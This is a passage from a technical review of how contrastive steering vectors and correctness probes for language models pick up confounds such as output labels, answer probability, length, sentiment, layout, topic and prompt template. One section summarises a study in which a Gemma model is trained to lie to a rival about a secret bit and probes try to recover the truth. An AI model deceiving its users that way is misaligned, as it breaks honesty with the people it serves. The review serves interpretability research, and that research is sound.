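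Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered "entailment" almost every time. It was right on more than 99% of entailment items and none of the 4,957 contradiction items. To correct this, they subtracted the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes, scaled the result to length 1, and added 1.5 times this vector at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose to 100%. The entailment items showed no side effects because the vector was not applied to them.

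The same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on 500 items from the entailment rules. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" twice without steering and 298 times with it. A routine check for side effects on unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions, would have missed this, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer there.

The test they recommend, cross-rule transfer, has four steps:

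1. Find rule families on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%.
2. Apply the vector to every item in those families, without first checking whether the item needs it.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, count how many of the new errors carry the target label, and check the change for statistical significance.
4. Classify the vector as a reasoning repair if accuracy stays at 95% or above, and as a label override if accuracy falls and the errors mostly carry the target label.

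The pass condition is too easy to meet, because a vector that does nothing also leaves accuracy at 99.6%. A pass is informative only if the same vector, at the same strength, also restores accuracy on the failing items.

### What went into the two averages

A model that gets no contradiction items right has no contradiction successes to average. According to the appendix, Yuan and Vlachos took 100 successes from few-shot prompts (prompts that include worked examples) and 100 failures from the model's baseline run, all on contradiction items. The successes ended in "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", so the vector points towards "contradiction", which is consistent with the 298 errors.

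Some simple algebra shows how complete the confound is. Let $t$ be +1 if the true answer is "entailment" and −1 if it is "contradiction", and let $o$ be the same for the model's output. Suppose the activation contains $t\,u + o\,w$, where $u$ is the direction for the logical relation and $w$ the direction for the output. In the appendix's pools, $t$ is −1 on both sides, while $o$ is −1 for successes and +1 for failures. The difference is

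$$(-u - w) - (-u + w) = -2w$$

No information about the logical relation remains. If worked examples appear only in the prompts for the successes, the vector also contains the effect of having examples.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yuan and Vlachos describe the successes as almost entirely entailment items and the failures as contradiction items, and they give the vector the opposite sign. The model would have answered "entailment" in both pools, so the output would cancel and the difference would be $2u$. Adding that vector shouldn't produce many false contradictions, so the appendix's account is more plausible.

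### How good the controls are

The model writes out some reasoning before it gives its label, and the most convincing control steers these two parts separately. Steering only the label token reproduced the full recovery on contradiction items without changing the reasoning, while steering only the reasoning recovered nothing.

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a much cruder intervention that adds a constant of 3.0 to the target label's logit. The two interventions had identical accuracy on three other reasoning tests. On these tests, Llama went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". Any two interventions that force the same answer get the same score, so the identical accuracy is only weak evidence that the two work alike. On CLUTRR, a test about family relations, accuracy stayed at exactly 50% even though every answer had flipped.

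Accuracy also drops with methods other than mean differences and with sentences that aren't artificial. A vector built from the first principal component of the activations cut accuracy on the entailment rules to 44.2%. Vectors built from failures on MNLI, the entailment dataset from the previous section, cut accuracy to 35.4% on a subset where the model had scored at least 95%.

Two other controls are harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos used a linear map between the two models' activations to transfer Llama's vector to Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, where it raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. They attribute this to similar label directions in the two models, but a shared direction for reasoning would also transfer. They also shuffled the success and failure labels before computing the vector, and the resulting vector still turned every answer into "contradiction". A full shuffle should cancel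 the answer label's contribution on average, but scaling the vector to length 1 magnifies any imbalance left by chance. If that happened here, another shuffle could just as easily have pushed answers towards "entailment".

The direct check would be to measure the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the direction that separates the two labels at the model's output. Yuan and Vlachos leave this for future work.

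It is also unclear whether a lower steering strength would have avoided the damage. They write that no strength restores contradictions without destroying entailments. But their table shows 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Accuracy falls only at 1.5, to 68.3%, and that is the strength they used in the transfer test. Repeating the transfer test at 0.5 would help settle this.

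Qwen doesn't count as a second test, because it scored only 45.2% on the entailment rules before steering. Its vector moved answers in the opposite direction from Llama's, cutting false contradictions from 270 to 129 out of 500 and raising accuracy to 74.2%. Yuan and Vlachos reasonably interpret these opposite movements as a sign that both vectors mostly encode a label preference. But they also report that steering raised Qwen's accuracy on contradiction items to 100%, which a push towards "entailment" shouldn't do.

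### Answers the model already finds likely

Correctness can coincide with probability even when no single label is involved. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, define the mass of an answer as the total probability of all the continuations that give it:

$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y)\,=\,a} P(y \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $y$ a continuation. An answer's "basin" is the set of continuations that reach it, and its mass is their total probability. If a model can reach the answer 12 by only two solutions, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the mass of 12 is 0.5.

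The hypothesis is that the more probability the model assigns to an answer, the further the activation at the answer's last token lies along a certain direction, and that this direction is the same for all questions. A second part of the hypothesis is that the activation at the end of the question should reflect how concentrated the model's probability is on a few answers. If the first part is right, a correct-minus-wrong vector may mostly reflect which answer the model found more likely.

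Yu and colleagues tested this on base versions of Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion), with questions about school science (ARC-Challenge), social bias (BBQ) and safety (SafetyBench). They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that score an activation by a weighted sum of its values, on two sets of answer pairs. The model assigned the correct answer much more probability mass than the wrong one in the aligned set, and much less in the conflicting set. They labeled the correct answer as the positive example in both sets.

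In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the aligned probes chose the correct answer more often than a simple log-probability baseline, and the conflicting probes chose it less often. Probes that had learned correctness should have picked similar answers whichever set they were trained on.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs in which both answers were wrong, with the more likely one as the positive example. The training pairs contained no correct answers, but the probes were good at identifying correct answers to new ARC-Challenge questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

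| Model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers only | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |

The likely explanation is that these models usually prefer the right answer, so ranking answers by mass also ranks them fairly well by correctness. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe has learned what is true. The margin over the baseline is also weak evidence. The baseline scores each answer's text on its own, whereas the masses come from the model's choice among the listed options, averaged over different orders. A probe could therefore beat the baseline without adding anything to the model's own choice.

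### One vector, opposite effects

Yu and colleagues ran the steering experiment on Gemma-3-4B-PT, the version without chat training. They averaged the correct-minus-wrong difference over 100 question pairs from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench to get one vector per dataset. They then added each vector at strengths up to 0.10 and measured the change in each answer's log-probability per token.

On both datasets, the answer that already had more probability mass gained more from steering, whether it was correct or wrong. The vector and its sign were the same in both cases. Someone who tested the vector only on questions the model tends to get right would conclude that it promotes correct answers.

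However, every pair used for these vectors was aligned. In the additive formula from the first section, correctness and probability were both fully imbalanced, so the vectors had to contain both if the model represents both. The experiment shows what a confounded vector does but can't show how a vector from balanced pairs would behave.

Yu and colleagues also built one correct-minus-wrong vector from 80 aligned pairs and another from 80 conflicting pairs. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto the two dimensions in which the pair differences vary most. If each vector is a correctness part plus or minus a probability part, the probability part must be the larger one in that plane. However, a smaller correctness part could lie outside the plane, since it includes only the dimensions with the most variation.

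Pairs with larger mass gaps also had longer differences that agreed better with one another, and they produced stronger vectors. Selecting clear-cut examples, or relying on Braun's finding that agreement between pairs predicts reliable steering, can therefore favour pairs in which the model already had a strong preference.

### Do such vectors ever represent concepts?

The paper's experiments are too narrow to show that vectors for correctness, safety or bias never represent those concepts, which is what its subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts", would mean if taken literally. All the experiments use questions with competing answers, and most use a fixed list of options. They don't cover vectors for traits such as a polite tone, where there may be no set of rival answers to compare. The reversal under steering comes from one small model and two datasets.

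The results are also weaker when the model writes freely. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write 128 solutions to each of several grade-school maths problems. In the conflicting training pairs, an average of 26 solutions per problem gave the correct answer and 102 gave the wrong one. A probe that followed mass alone would have learned to score unlikely answers higher. The probe trained on these pairs still picked a correct solution for 70.74% of 188 test questions, against 78.72% for the aligned probe, a difference of 15 questions.

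A separate experiment shows that a probe can confuse a concept with the favoured answer even when the model represents the concept clearly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them can't tell the two apart. The probes were evaluated by AUROC, which is how often a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On rival trials, with a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had 1.000.

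The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The score of a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying.

For factual questions, the issue is whether activations carry information about correctness beyond the probability the model gives each answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe to choose among repeated answers and found the largest gains where the model had no preference for the correct one. *Inside-Out* (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge by comparing a probe with the model's own answer probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that the model's output accounts for most of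 the probe's apparent advantage, which is mainly due to a badly placed threshold between "correct" and "incorrect". The remaining advantage of 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC is small, but it suggests that activations do carry some additional information.

Reading a concept from activations is easier than steering with it. When Jayabahu added the direction from the mixed trials to the lying Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested. The ally-trained direction was a worse guide to the truth, but it had much more effect on the answers of a Gemma model that lied on instruction.

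Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap in a 3-million-parameter model that they trained on arithmetic puzzles. By the end of a solution, probes could tell whether it was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet in one comparison on 256 puzzles, a mean-difference vector fixed five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, while a vector optimised directly for correct answers fixed five and spoiled three. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about large ones, but they show that a probe can read a concept even when the concept doesn't provide a useful steering vector.

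### Balancing by answer probability

The first step in removing this confound from the data is to measure answer probabilities on the model that the vector will steer, since another model may prefer different answers. For multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues counterbalance the order of the options, average each answer's logit, and convert the averages to probabilities. Free text requires sampling many replies and deciding which give the same answer. With 64 samples, an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences in probability are hard to measure.

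Even with equal numbers of aligned pairs, where the model finds the correct answer likelier, and conflicting pairs, where it finds it less likely, the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities may not average zero, because the gaps can differ in size. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the log ratio is +2 in each of 80 aligned pairs and −2 in each of 20 conflicting ones. The average is 1.2. Giving each group half of the total weight brings it to zero, but each conflicting pair then counts four times as much as an aligned one, and the vector is as noisy as one from 64 equally weighted pairs. If the model is right 99% of the time, there may be hardly any conflicting pairs to weight.

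Balancing probability can still leave related confounds in place. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at whether a model, when asked afterwards, judges its own answer to be correct. Crossing this judgement with actual correctness gives four groups: correct and endorsed ($A$), correct and rejected ($B$), wrong and endorsed ($C$), wrong and rejected ($D$). The balanced correctness vector is

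$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is a group's mean activation. Each bracket compares correct and wrong answers that the model judged in the same way, so the judgement cancels if its effect adds to that of correctness. The same formula works for answer probability, with "likely" and "unlikely" in place of "endorsed" and "rejected".

Lu tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, an ordinary correct-minus-wrong vector from one subject, applied to the other, tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The balanced vector also ranked these answers worse than chance in every combination. The pattern persisted after Lu adjusted for the likelihood and length of the answers. These cases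 are unusual by design, so the result doesn't rule out a correctness vector that works within one subject, but it suggests that balancing alone won't produce one that works everywhere.

In a task with only two labels, balancing correctness against the output label can remove the whole vector. In the algebra above, a success is any item where $t$ and $o$ are equal. When the two labels are equally common, the successes average to $\tfrac{1}{2}[(u + w) + (-u - w)] = 0$, and the failures also average to zero. The steering vector is therefore zero unless the model separately represents whether its output agrees with the truth.

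It may be better to change the target behaviour from "answers correctly" to "recognises a contradiction", and to compare contradiction items with entailment items on which the model gives the same output. Both kinds are plentiful for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct because it answers "entailment" to nearly everything. The output cancels and the difference is $-2u$, which points towards contradiction. It is not known whether adding this vector would change the model's answers. The two sets would also still need matching for wording, since different rules produced them.

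## Length, sentiment, layout and topic in free-text pairs

The two texts in a free-text pair can differ in length, sentiment, layout and topic at once, whereas multiple-choice pairs differ only in the answer letter.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) print one example pair for each of five traits. They used 50 pairs per trait to build mean-difference vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the examples, not a measurement from the paper.

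| Target | Positive prompt asks for | Negative prompt asks for | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | a professional email on quarterly performance | a text to a friend about the quarter | medium, recipient, subject, probable length |
| Politeness | a diplomatic response to a colleague's criticism | a blunt reply to a critic | recipient, sentiment, probable length |
| Agreeableness | a warm response to a colleague's proposal | sharp pushback on the proposal | sentiment, support or opposition |
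| Truthfulness | an accurate summary of an event | invented details about the event | task (summary or fiction) |
| Sentiment | an enthusiastic review of a product the writer loved | a negative review of a product the writer disliked | strength of feeling |

The two sides of the formality pair differ in at least three ways besides register. A professional email has a greeting, a sign-off and several sentences in between, while a text to a friend may be a single line. The recipients also differ, and the email is about a company's results while the text could be about the sender's own three months. If the other 49 pairs are similar, steering towards "formality" may also make answers longer or turn them into business emails.

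The sentiment pair is much better matched because both prompts ask for a product review. But "enthusiastic" is a stronger word than "negative", so the vector may encode how intense the sentiment is as well as whether it is positive or negative.

Venkatesh and Kurapath scored the steered text with a classifier for each trait. These scores don't reveal this kind of contamination and may even rise because of it, since a reply that looks like a business email will probably count as formal. Their results also suggest that much can change without affecting the trait score. Adding random unit vectors at right angles to the steering vector barely changed the scores, with average differences of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a separate test, random vectors as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits between 54% and 105% as far as the steering vector did. The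 random vectors in the two tests may have had different lengths, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a steady trait score is still weak evidence that nothing else changed.

### Length

Thorough, honest or polite answers are often long, because detail, caveats and courtesies take words. This difference in length matters because steering can change how long a reply is. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared requests with and without a length limit, such as answering in at most three sentences. They report that the resulting vectors help control the length of the reply.

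Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured how far this control goes. They computed mean-difference vectors from verbose and terse texts matched by prompt and added them to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models reasoned step by step. They then took the median answer length in tokens, excluding any answers that never ended or got stuck in repetition.

Positive strengths gradually lengthened the answers. Qwen's median answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, the models began to run on towards the 2,048-token limit. Negative strengths shortened the answers only slightly before the models started to return nothing.

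| Model | Strengths with few failures | Greatest shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to 40 | about 15%, at −25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to 8 | about 30%, at −6 |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to 4 | about 27%, at −4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to 200 | about 12%, at −160 |

The strengths differ so much partly because the activations' average size at the steered layer is about 9 in Llama and 403 in Gemma. Each point is based on only about ten prompts, so the percentages are rough.

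If a length component in another vector acts like Bhandari and Wade's vectors, adding it will lengthen answers gradually, but subtracting it will barely shorten them before the output breaks down. A researcher who checks only negative strengths could therefore miss it. Accuracy tests might not reveal it either, because when Bhandari and Wade steered for moderately longer answers, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by only about 0.6 percentage points in Qwen and a little over 2 in Gemma and Mistral. These figures are interpolated estimates.

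*But what is your honest answer?* (2025) comes closest to measuring a leak. It uses steering to produce honest alternatives that can help a language model judge a response. Steering shortened ordinary responses from an average of 593 characters to 350 (41%), and responses to prompts meant to provoke unwanted behaviour from 679 to 385 (43%).

The drop in reply length could come from a length imbalance in the contrastive pairs, from the strength of the steering, or from honesty itself, if the model stopped padding its answers with flattery. The drop is larger than one might expect from a length component alone, because Bhandari and Wade's vectors, which were built to shorten output, cut length by at most about 30% before the output collapsed. The comparison is loose, since they counted tokens in step-by-step reasoning and the honesty experiment counted characters in replies. Comparing the lengths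 of the positive and negative texts would be an easy first check, and testing a vector built from length-matched pairs would be a better one.

For sycophancy, the evidence is indirect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, involves no steering, but it reports the rank correlation between response length and the sycophancy scores that judge models gave to 1,200 responses. The correlation was weak overall (0.178) but often stronger within single categories of prompt, reaching 0.548 for pressure from an authority and 0.510 for unethical proposals. In one category, egotistical validation, it was −0.163 because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive.

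A vector built from high-scoring and low-scoring replies like these would usually include a length component, whose direction depends on the kind of sycophancy in the dataset. A dataset about deferring to authority would probably produce a vector that lengthens answers, while one about flattering the user might produce a vector that shortens them. Mixing the two would cancel some of the length component, but a researcher would have to measure the replies' lengths to know how much.

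### Sentiment

Datasets for politeness, agreeableness or supportiveness tend to have more pleasant text on the positive side. In the agreeableness pair above, the positive prompt asks for warmth and support for the proposal, while the negative prompt asks for sharpness and opposition. Someone who wanted a warmer tone could end up with a vector that makes the model approve of bad ideas. The dataset can separate tone from agreement by including warm rejections and curt approvals, which are both easy to write.

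Steering can change the sentiment of a model's text. Bhandari and Wade built vectors from positive and negative texts. These worked in all three models they tried, but lowered maths accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points in the uncompressed versions. Xenos and colleagues steered three models towards basic emotions such as anger and fear. Ordinary mean-difference vectors raised the emotion scores from 17–23 out of 100 to 59–79, and the text stayed fluent and relevant to the prompt.

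These results show that sentiment directions exist and affect the output, but they are only indirect evidence that sentiment leaks into vectors for other behaviours. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment reduced refusals. This evidence is also indirect, because it concerns the side effects of a sentiment vector, which may come from overlap inside the model.

A researcher could measure the off-target shift directly by scoring the sentiment of politeness-steered text. To find out whether the dataset caused the shift, they could rebuild the vector from messages in which good and bad news are equally common on both sides of the pairs.

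### Lists and markdown

Layout differences often come from the source of the text. Chat models often use headings, bold type and bullet lists, so model-written positives differ in layout from human-written negatives, whatever the target behaviour. The same happens when the positives come from one model and the negatives from another that formats its answers differently.

Stolfo and colleagues found directions for many kinds of layout. They paired plain requests with copies that added a formatting instruction, such as giving the answer as valid JSON, and computed mean-difference vectors at the last token of the prompt. They tested the vectors in Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, on requests with the formatting instructions removed. Steering raised the share of answers that met the missing instruction from about 10% to about 30%. The test set also included instructions to answer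 in a particular language, so these figures don't describe layout alone.

To see which tokens a vector promotes, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into logits. The bullet-list vector gave high scores to bullet symbols and asterisks, and the JSON vector gave high scores to opening brackets and the word "json". If an honesty or helpfulness vector also gave these tokens high scores, it would probably contain a layout component. The calculation skips the layers after the steered one, so it can miss a component that acts through them.

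The way Stolfo and colleagues applied these vectors makes them gentler than an accidental layout component would be. At each token, they measured how far the activation already lay along the layout direction and added only enough to reach the average for prompts with the instruction:

$$c = \bar z - h^{\top}u$$

Here $u$ is the layout direction scaled to length 1, $h$ is the current activation, $\bar z$ is the average position along $u$ for prompts with the instruction, and $c$ is the amount of $u$ to add. If an answer is already a bullet list, $c$ should be close to zero. Ordinary steering with a contaminated vector pushes towards lists by the same amount whether or not the answer already has one, so it can move the activation further along $u$ than a normal list would.

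As with sentiment, this is good evidence that steering can change layout, but only indirect evidence that layout contaminates other vectors. Such contamination would be easy to look for by counting bullet points and headings in steered and unsteered answers, which doesn't require a judge.

### Topic

The best evidence of damage concerns topic. As the first section described, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 when Xenos and colleagues planted a topic skew. In their main experiments on the same benchmark, unsteered models scored between 0.15 and 0.17. If the baseline was similar for the ten concepts in the planted-topic experiment, steering added about 0.40 with the natural mix of topics and about 0.15 with the skewed mix. The skew would then have removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of steering.

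It is less clear what went wrong in the text, because the score is a harmonic mean of three ratings and a drop in any one can lower it sharply. For example, a vector that steers every answer towards one subject could lower the instruction-following rating even while expressing the concept well.

Real topic differences may also do less harm. Xenos and colleagues defined the topics by clustering the model's activations, so the groups are well separated in the space the vector occupies. Two subjects that a person would consider different may lie much closer together.

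Xenos and colleagues subtracted the average over all ten concepts, so a skew that all ten shared equally would have cancelled. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, observe that every question in the standard corrigibility dataset is about changing how a language model behaves. They suggest that vectors from this dataset may include features for computer science and language modelling, though they don't measure this. The topic should also cancel, because both copies of each question share it, unless the model represents consent differently when the conversation is about AI.

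A constant topic creates a different problem by leaving the target behaviour poorly defined. In this dataset, a model that accepts changes to itself and a model that accepts whatever the user proposes give the same answers. One question asks whether the model consents to being made less helpful to users who don't pay. The corrigible answer is "Yes, I consent", while the other is a refusal that describes the change as unhelpful. The positive answer is therefore also the affirmative one, and arguably shows less concern for users. If many questions have this pattern, the vector will contain a general push towards "yes". Asking the steered model to agree to something unrelated, such as moving a meeting, would help to reveal this push.

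A steering vector can also pick up topic along with a behaviour, even when the pairs are well matched. Stolfo and colleagues' pairs for answering in Urdu differ only in the added instruction, but the tokens the vector promotes most include "Islam" and "Pakistan". The Hindi vector promotes "Indian" and "India". Stolfo and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the vectors capture the instructions, but someone who wants an answer in Urdu may not want it to be about Pakistan. The token scores alone don't establish that the steered answers would drift towards these topics. If they did drift, the cause would probably be the model's own association between a language and a country, which rebalancing the requests wouldn't remove.

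### Refusal prompts from different datasets

Researchers often build refusal directions by comparing harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another, so the two sets may also differ in subject, wording and length.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, checked the topics in data of this kind. They built eleven directions for different reasons to decline a request, such as hate speech, missing information or a task the model can't do. Each direction was the mean activation on 32 prompts that a model should decline minus the mean on 32 benign prompts, except that the over-refusal direction replaced the prompts to decline with ones that only look harmful. Ten of the directions shared a pool of benign prompts from a single dataset, and nine of those ten took their prompts to decline from other datasets.

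Joad and colleagues tested whether the directions merely reflected topics by having a language model label the subject of every prompt on the "decline" side, without giving it the prompt's category. They merged the labels into 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, contained 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all eleven categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten.

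Joad and colleagues conclude that topic alone can't explain why the directions differ. That is plausible, but how much topic enters a vector depends on the proportion of each domain in each category, and a domain can appear in every category while being much more common in some than in others.

The check also says nothing about topics that all the directions might share. Write $\mu_s$ and $\mu_r$ for the mean activations of two categories and $\mu_0$ for the mean of the benign pool. The two directions are $\mu_s - \mu_0$ and $\mu_r - \mu_0$, and the difference between them is

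$$(\mu_s - \mu_0) - (\mu_r - \mu_0) = \mu_s - \mu_r$$

Every direction is computed with the same benign pool, so the pool cancels out of this comparison but still affects each direction. Joad and colleagues didn't label the benign prompts. If most of them were about cooking, for example, every direction would point partly away from cooking, and the topic labels on the refusal prompts wouldn't reveal it. This shared component would also make the directions look more alike than the refusals are.

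In a second experiment, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite each set of 32 prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma-2-9B-IT with it on 50 harmful requests, and classified the reasons Gemma gave for refusing.

| Rewriting | Refusals with the new reason, unsteered | Same, steered |
|---|---|---|
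| Safety to missing capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing capability to safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | 26 | 30 |

The large rise from 6 to 26 suggests that the direction represents the reason for refusing and not just the subject. The other changes are small or go the wrong way. The comparison also lacks a control, because the baseline is the unsteered model. Steering with the direction from the original prompts would show how much of each change is due to the rewriting.

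### When a difference belongs to the behaviour

Some properties that correlate with a behaviour are part of it rather than spurious. A thorough explanation needs more words than a superficial one, for example, so we should expect a steering vector for thoroughness to make answers longer too.

Length is a mediator if the behaviour makes answers longer and the extra length then produces some of the behaviour's effects. It is a spurious feature if the positive answers are longer for some other reason, such as a wordier author. The mean difference looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the vector which one applies.

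*The Granularity Gap* has this problem with its sycophancy scores, which correlate with reply length. Judges may give longer replies higher scores, or longer replies may contain more flattery because praise takes words. Scores for egotistical validation correlate negatively with length, which is evidence against judges simply rewarding length but doesn't show how much each explanation contributes to the other scores. If judge bias explains the correlation, length is spurious and a researcher should match it across pairs. If flattery itself takes more words, matching length exactly would remove part of the behaviour.

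Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, provide a useful analogy, though they study persona prompts and not steering vectors. They gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and then adjusted the results for length. Three effects responded differently:

- Most models gave answers with more expert depth and more complete procedures when they had a role. These gains survived the adjustment.
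- Most models also made slightly more unsupported specific claims, such as invented statistics and citations. This effect disappeared after the adjustment, which fits the explanation that longer, more elaborate answers leave more room for such claims. It was small to begin with, at no more than 2.5 percentage points in any model.
- Accuracy in following explicit instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Adjusting for length made almost no difference.

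If steering works in a similar way, an "expert" vector from length-matched pairs should keep most of the depth, lose some of the unsupported detail, and do little for instruction-following. Matching the lengths makes sense for someone who wants expertise without the elaboration, but not for someone who wants the model to answer as experts normally do.

Often only part of a difference is natural. Suppose (with invented numbers) that experts need 15 more tokens than other people to answer the same questions, but the expert answers in a dataset are 40 tokens longer. Then 15 of the 40 extra tokens belong to the behaviour and 25 are spurious. One way to estimate the natural difference is to have the same writers answer the same questions in both styles.

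A practical test is whether a good example of the behaviour could lack the property. A polite message can contain bad news, so positive sentiment isn't part of politeness. A helpful answer can be plain prose, so bullet lists aren't part of helpfulness, though they may well be part of writing a checklist. Topic is harder to separate from refusal, because a request's subject is often part of what makes it harmful. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports, for one model architecture, that topic-matched comparisons gave purer refusal directions that had no practical effect.

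Matching can also introduce new differences. Making superficial answers as long as thorough ones requires padding, which adds filler and repetition to the negative side. The resulting vector will no longer lengthen answers, but it may steer away from repetition as well as towards thoroughness. Cutting the thorough answers instead may leave them abrupt or incomplete. Rereading the pairs after matching is therefore worthwhile, because the writing on one side may have become less natural.

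## Prompt templates and the token where activations are read

Well-matched texts can still give a poor steering vector, because the vector also depends on the prompt template and the token where activations are read. The template adds its own wording and layout, and the token determines which stage of the model's processing the vector captures.

### Seven templates for the same questions

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues tested. Braun's thesis reports the experiment in more detail. The positive and negative prompts can differ in three ways: the appended answer, as in CAA; an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour; and five worked examples that do the same. The seven templates cover every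 combination of one or more of these differences.

If the template included an answer, the activation was read at the answer token. Otherwise it was read at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Each vector was built from 250 training samples and tested on 500 questions, always in the same plain format.

With every template, steering moved the average answer towards the target behaviour, and no template was clearly better than the others. Depending on the template, 29% to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way. The choice of dataset mattered much more. On the six most steerable datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of samples moved the wrong way, compared with about half on the six least steerable.

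Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, not on the template. This is plausible for the outcome he measured, the gap between two answer logits. But two vectors with the same effect on that gap could affect length, tone or layout differently. He also notes that the fixed test format may have favoured the plain template with an appended answer.

### What low cosines between templates mean

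The vectors had similar average effects but often pointed in very different directions, even though they came from the same questions.

| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| All seven templates | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Templates with an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Templates with an appended answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Templates without an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

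Sampling noise can't explain this, because two vectors from the same template have a cosine above 0.99 when each is computed from at least 200 samples. Part of the gap comes from the token where activations are read. At an appended letter, the model is about to write a closing bracket, whereas at the end of an open prompt it is about to choose a letter. But the wording must matter too, because the three templates without an appended answer all use the end of the prompt, and their vectors still have cosines of at most 0.44 with each other.

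The vectors may contain template content. If two vectors of equal length share a behaviour part, and their template parts are at right angles to it and to each other, their cosine is the behaviour part's share of the squared length. A cosine of 0.4 would then mean that template content makes up 60% of each vector's squared length. Alternatively, the model may have several directions that promote the same answer, and each template may yield a different one. Braun prefers this explanation, describing the vectors as different linear approximations of a behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly.

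The effects of different templates correlate strongly across datasets, at above 0.8 for many pairs. The correlations are much more mixed across individual questions, where the template with only worked examples correlates negatively with many of the others. If the vectors differed only in template content that had no effect on the answer, they would move the same questions in the same direction. The parts that differ must therefore affect the output, but they could be either template content that influences the answer or alternative directions for the behaviour.

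Answer letters might explain the negative correlations. If four of the five worked examples on the positive side have the answer A, the same examples with opposite answers have four Bs, and the vector could push the model towards one letter. This is a guess, but balancing the letters within the examples would test it.

A more general test is to take the vector from one template, remove its projection onto the vector from another, and steer with the remainder on prompts in a third format. If the remainder still produces the behaviour, the model has more than one direction that can produce it. If the remainder changes only the wording or layout, it probably encodes features of the template.

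The comparison also shows why agreement between pairs is a poor guide to quality. When prompts had an instruction and no appended answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector on most datasets, but vectors from these templates steered no better than the others. The agreement was probably high because every pair repeats the same instruction wording, so every difference contains it. Braun found that agreement predicts steerability across datasets within one template, but this doesn't seem to hold across templates.

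### When the format reaches the output

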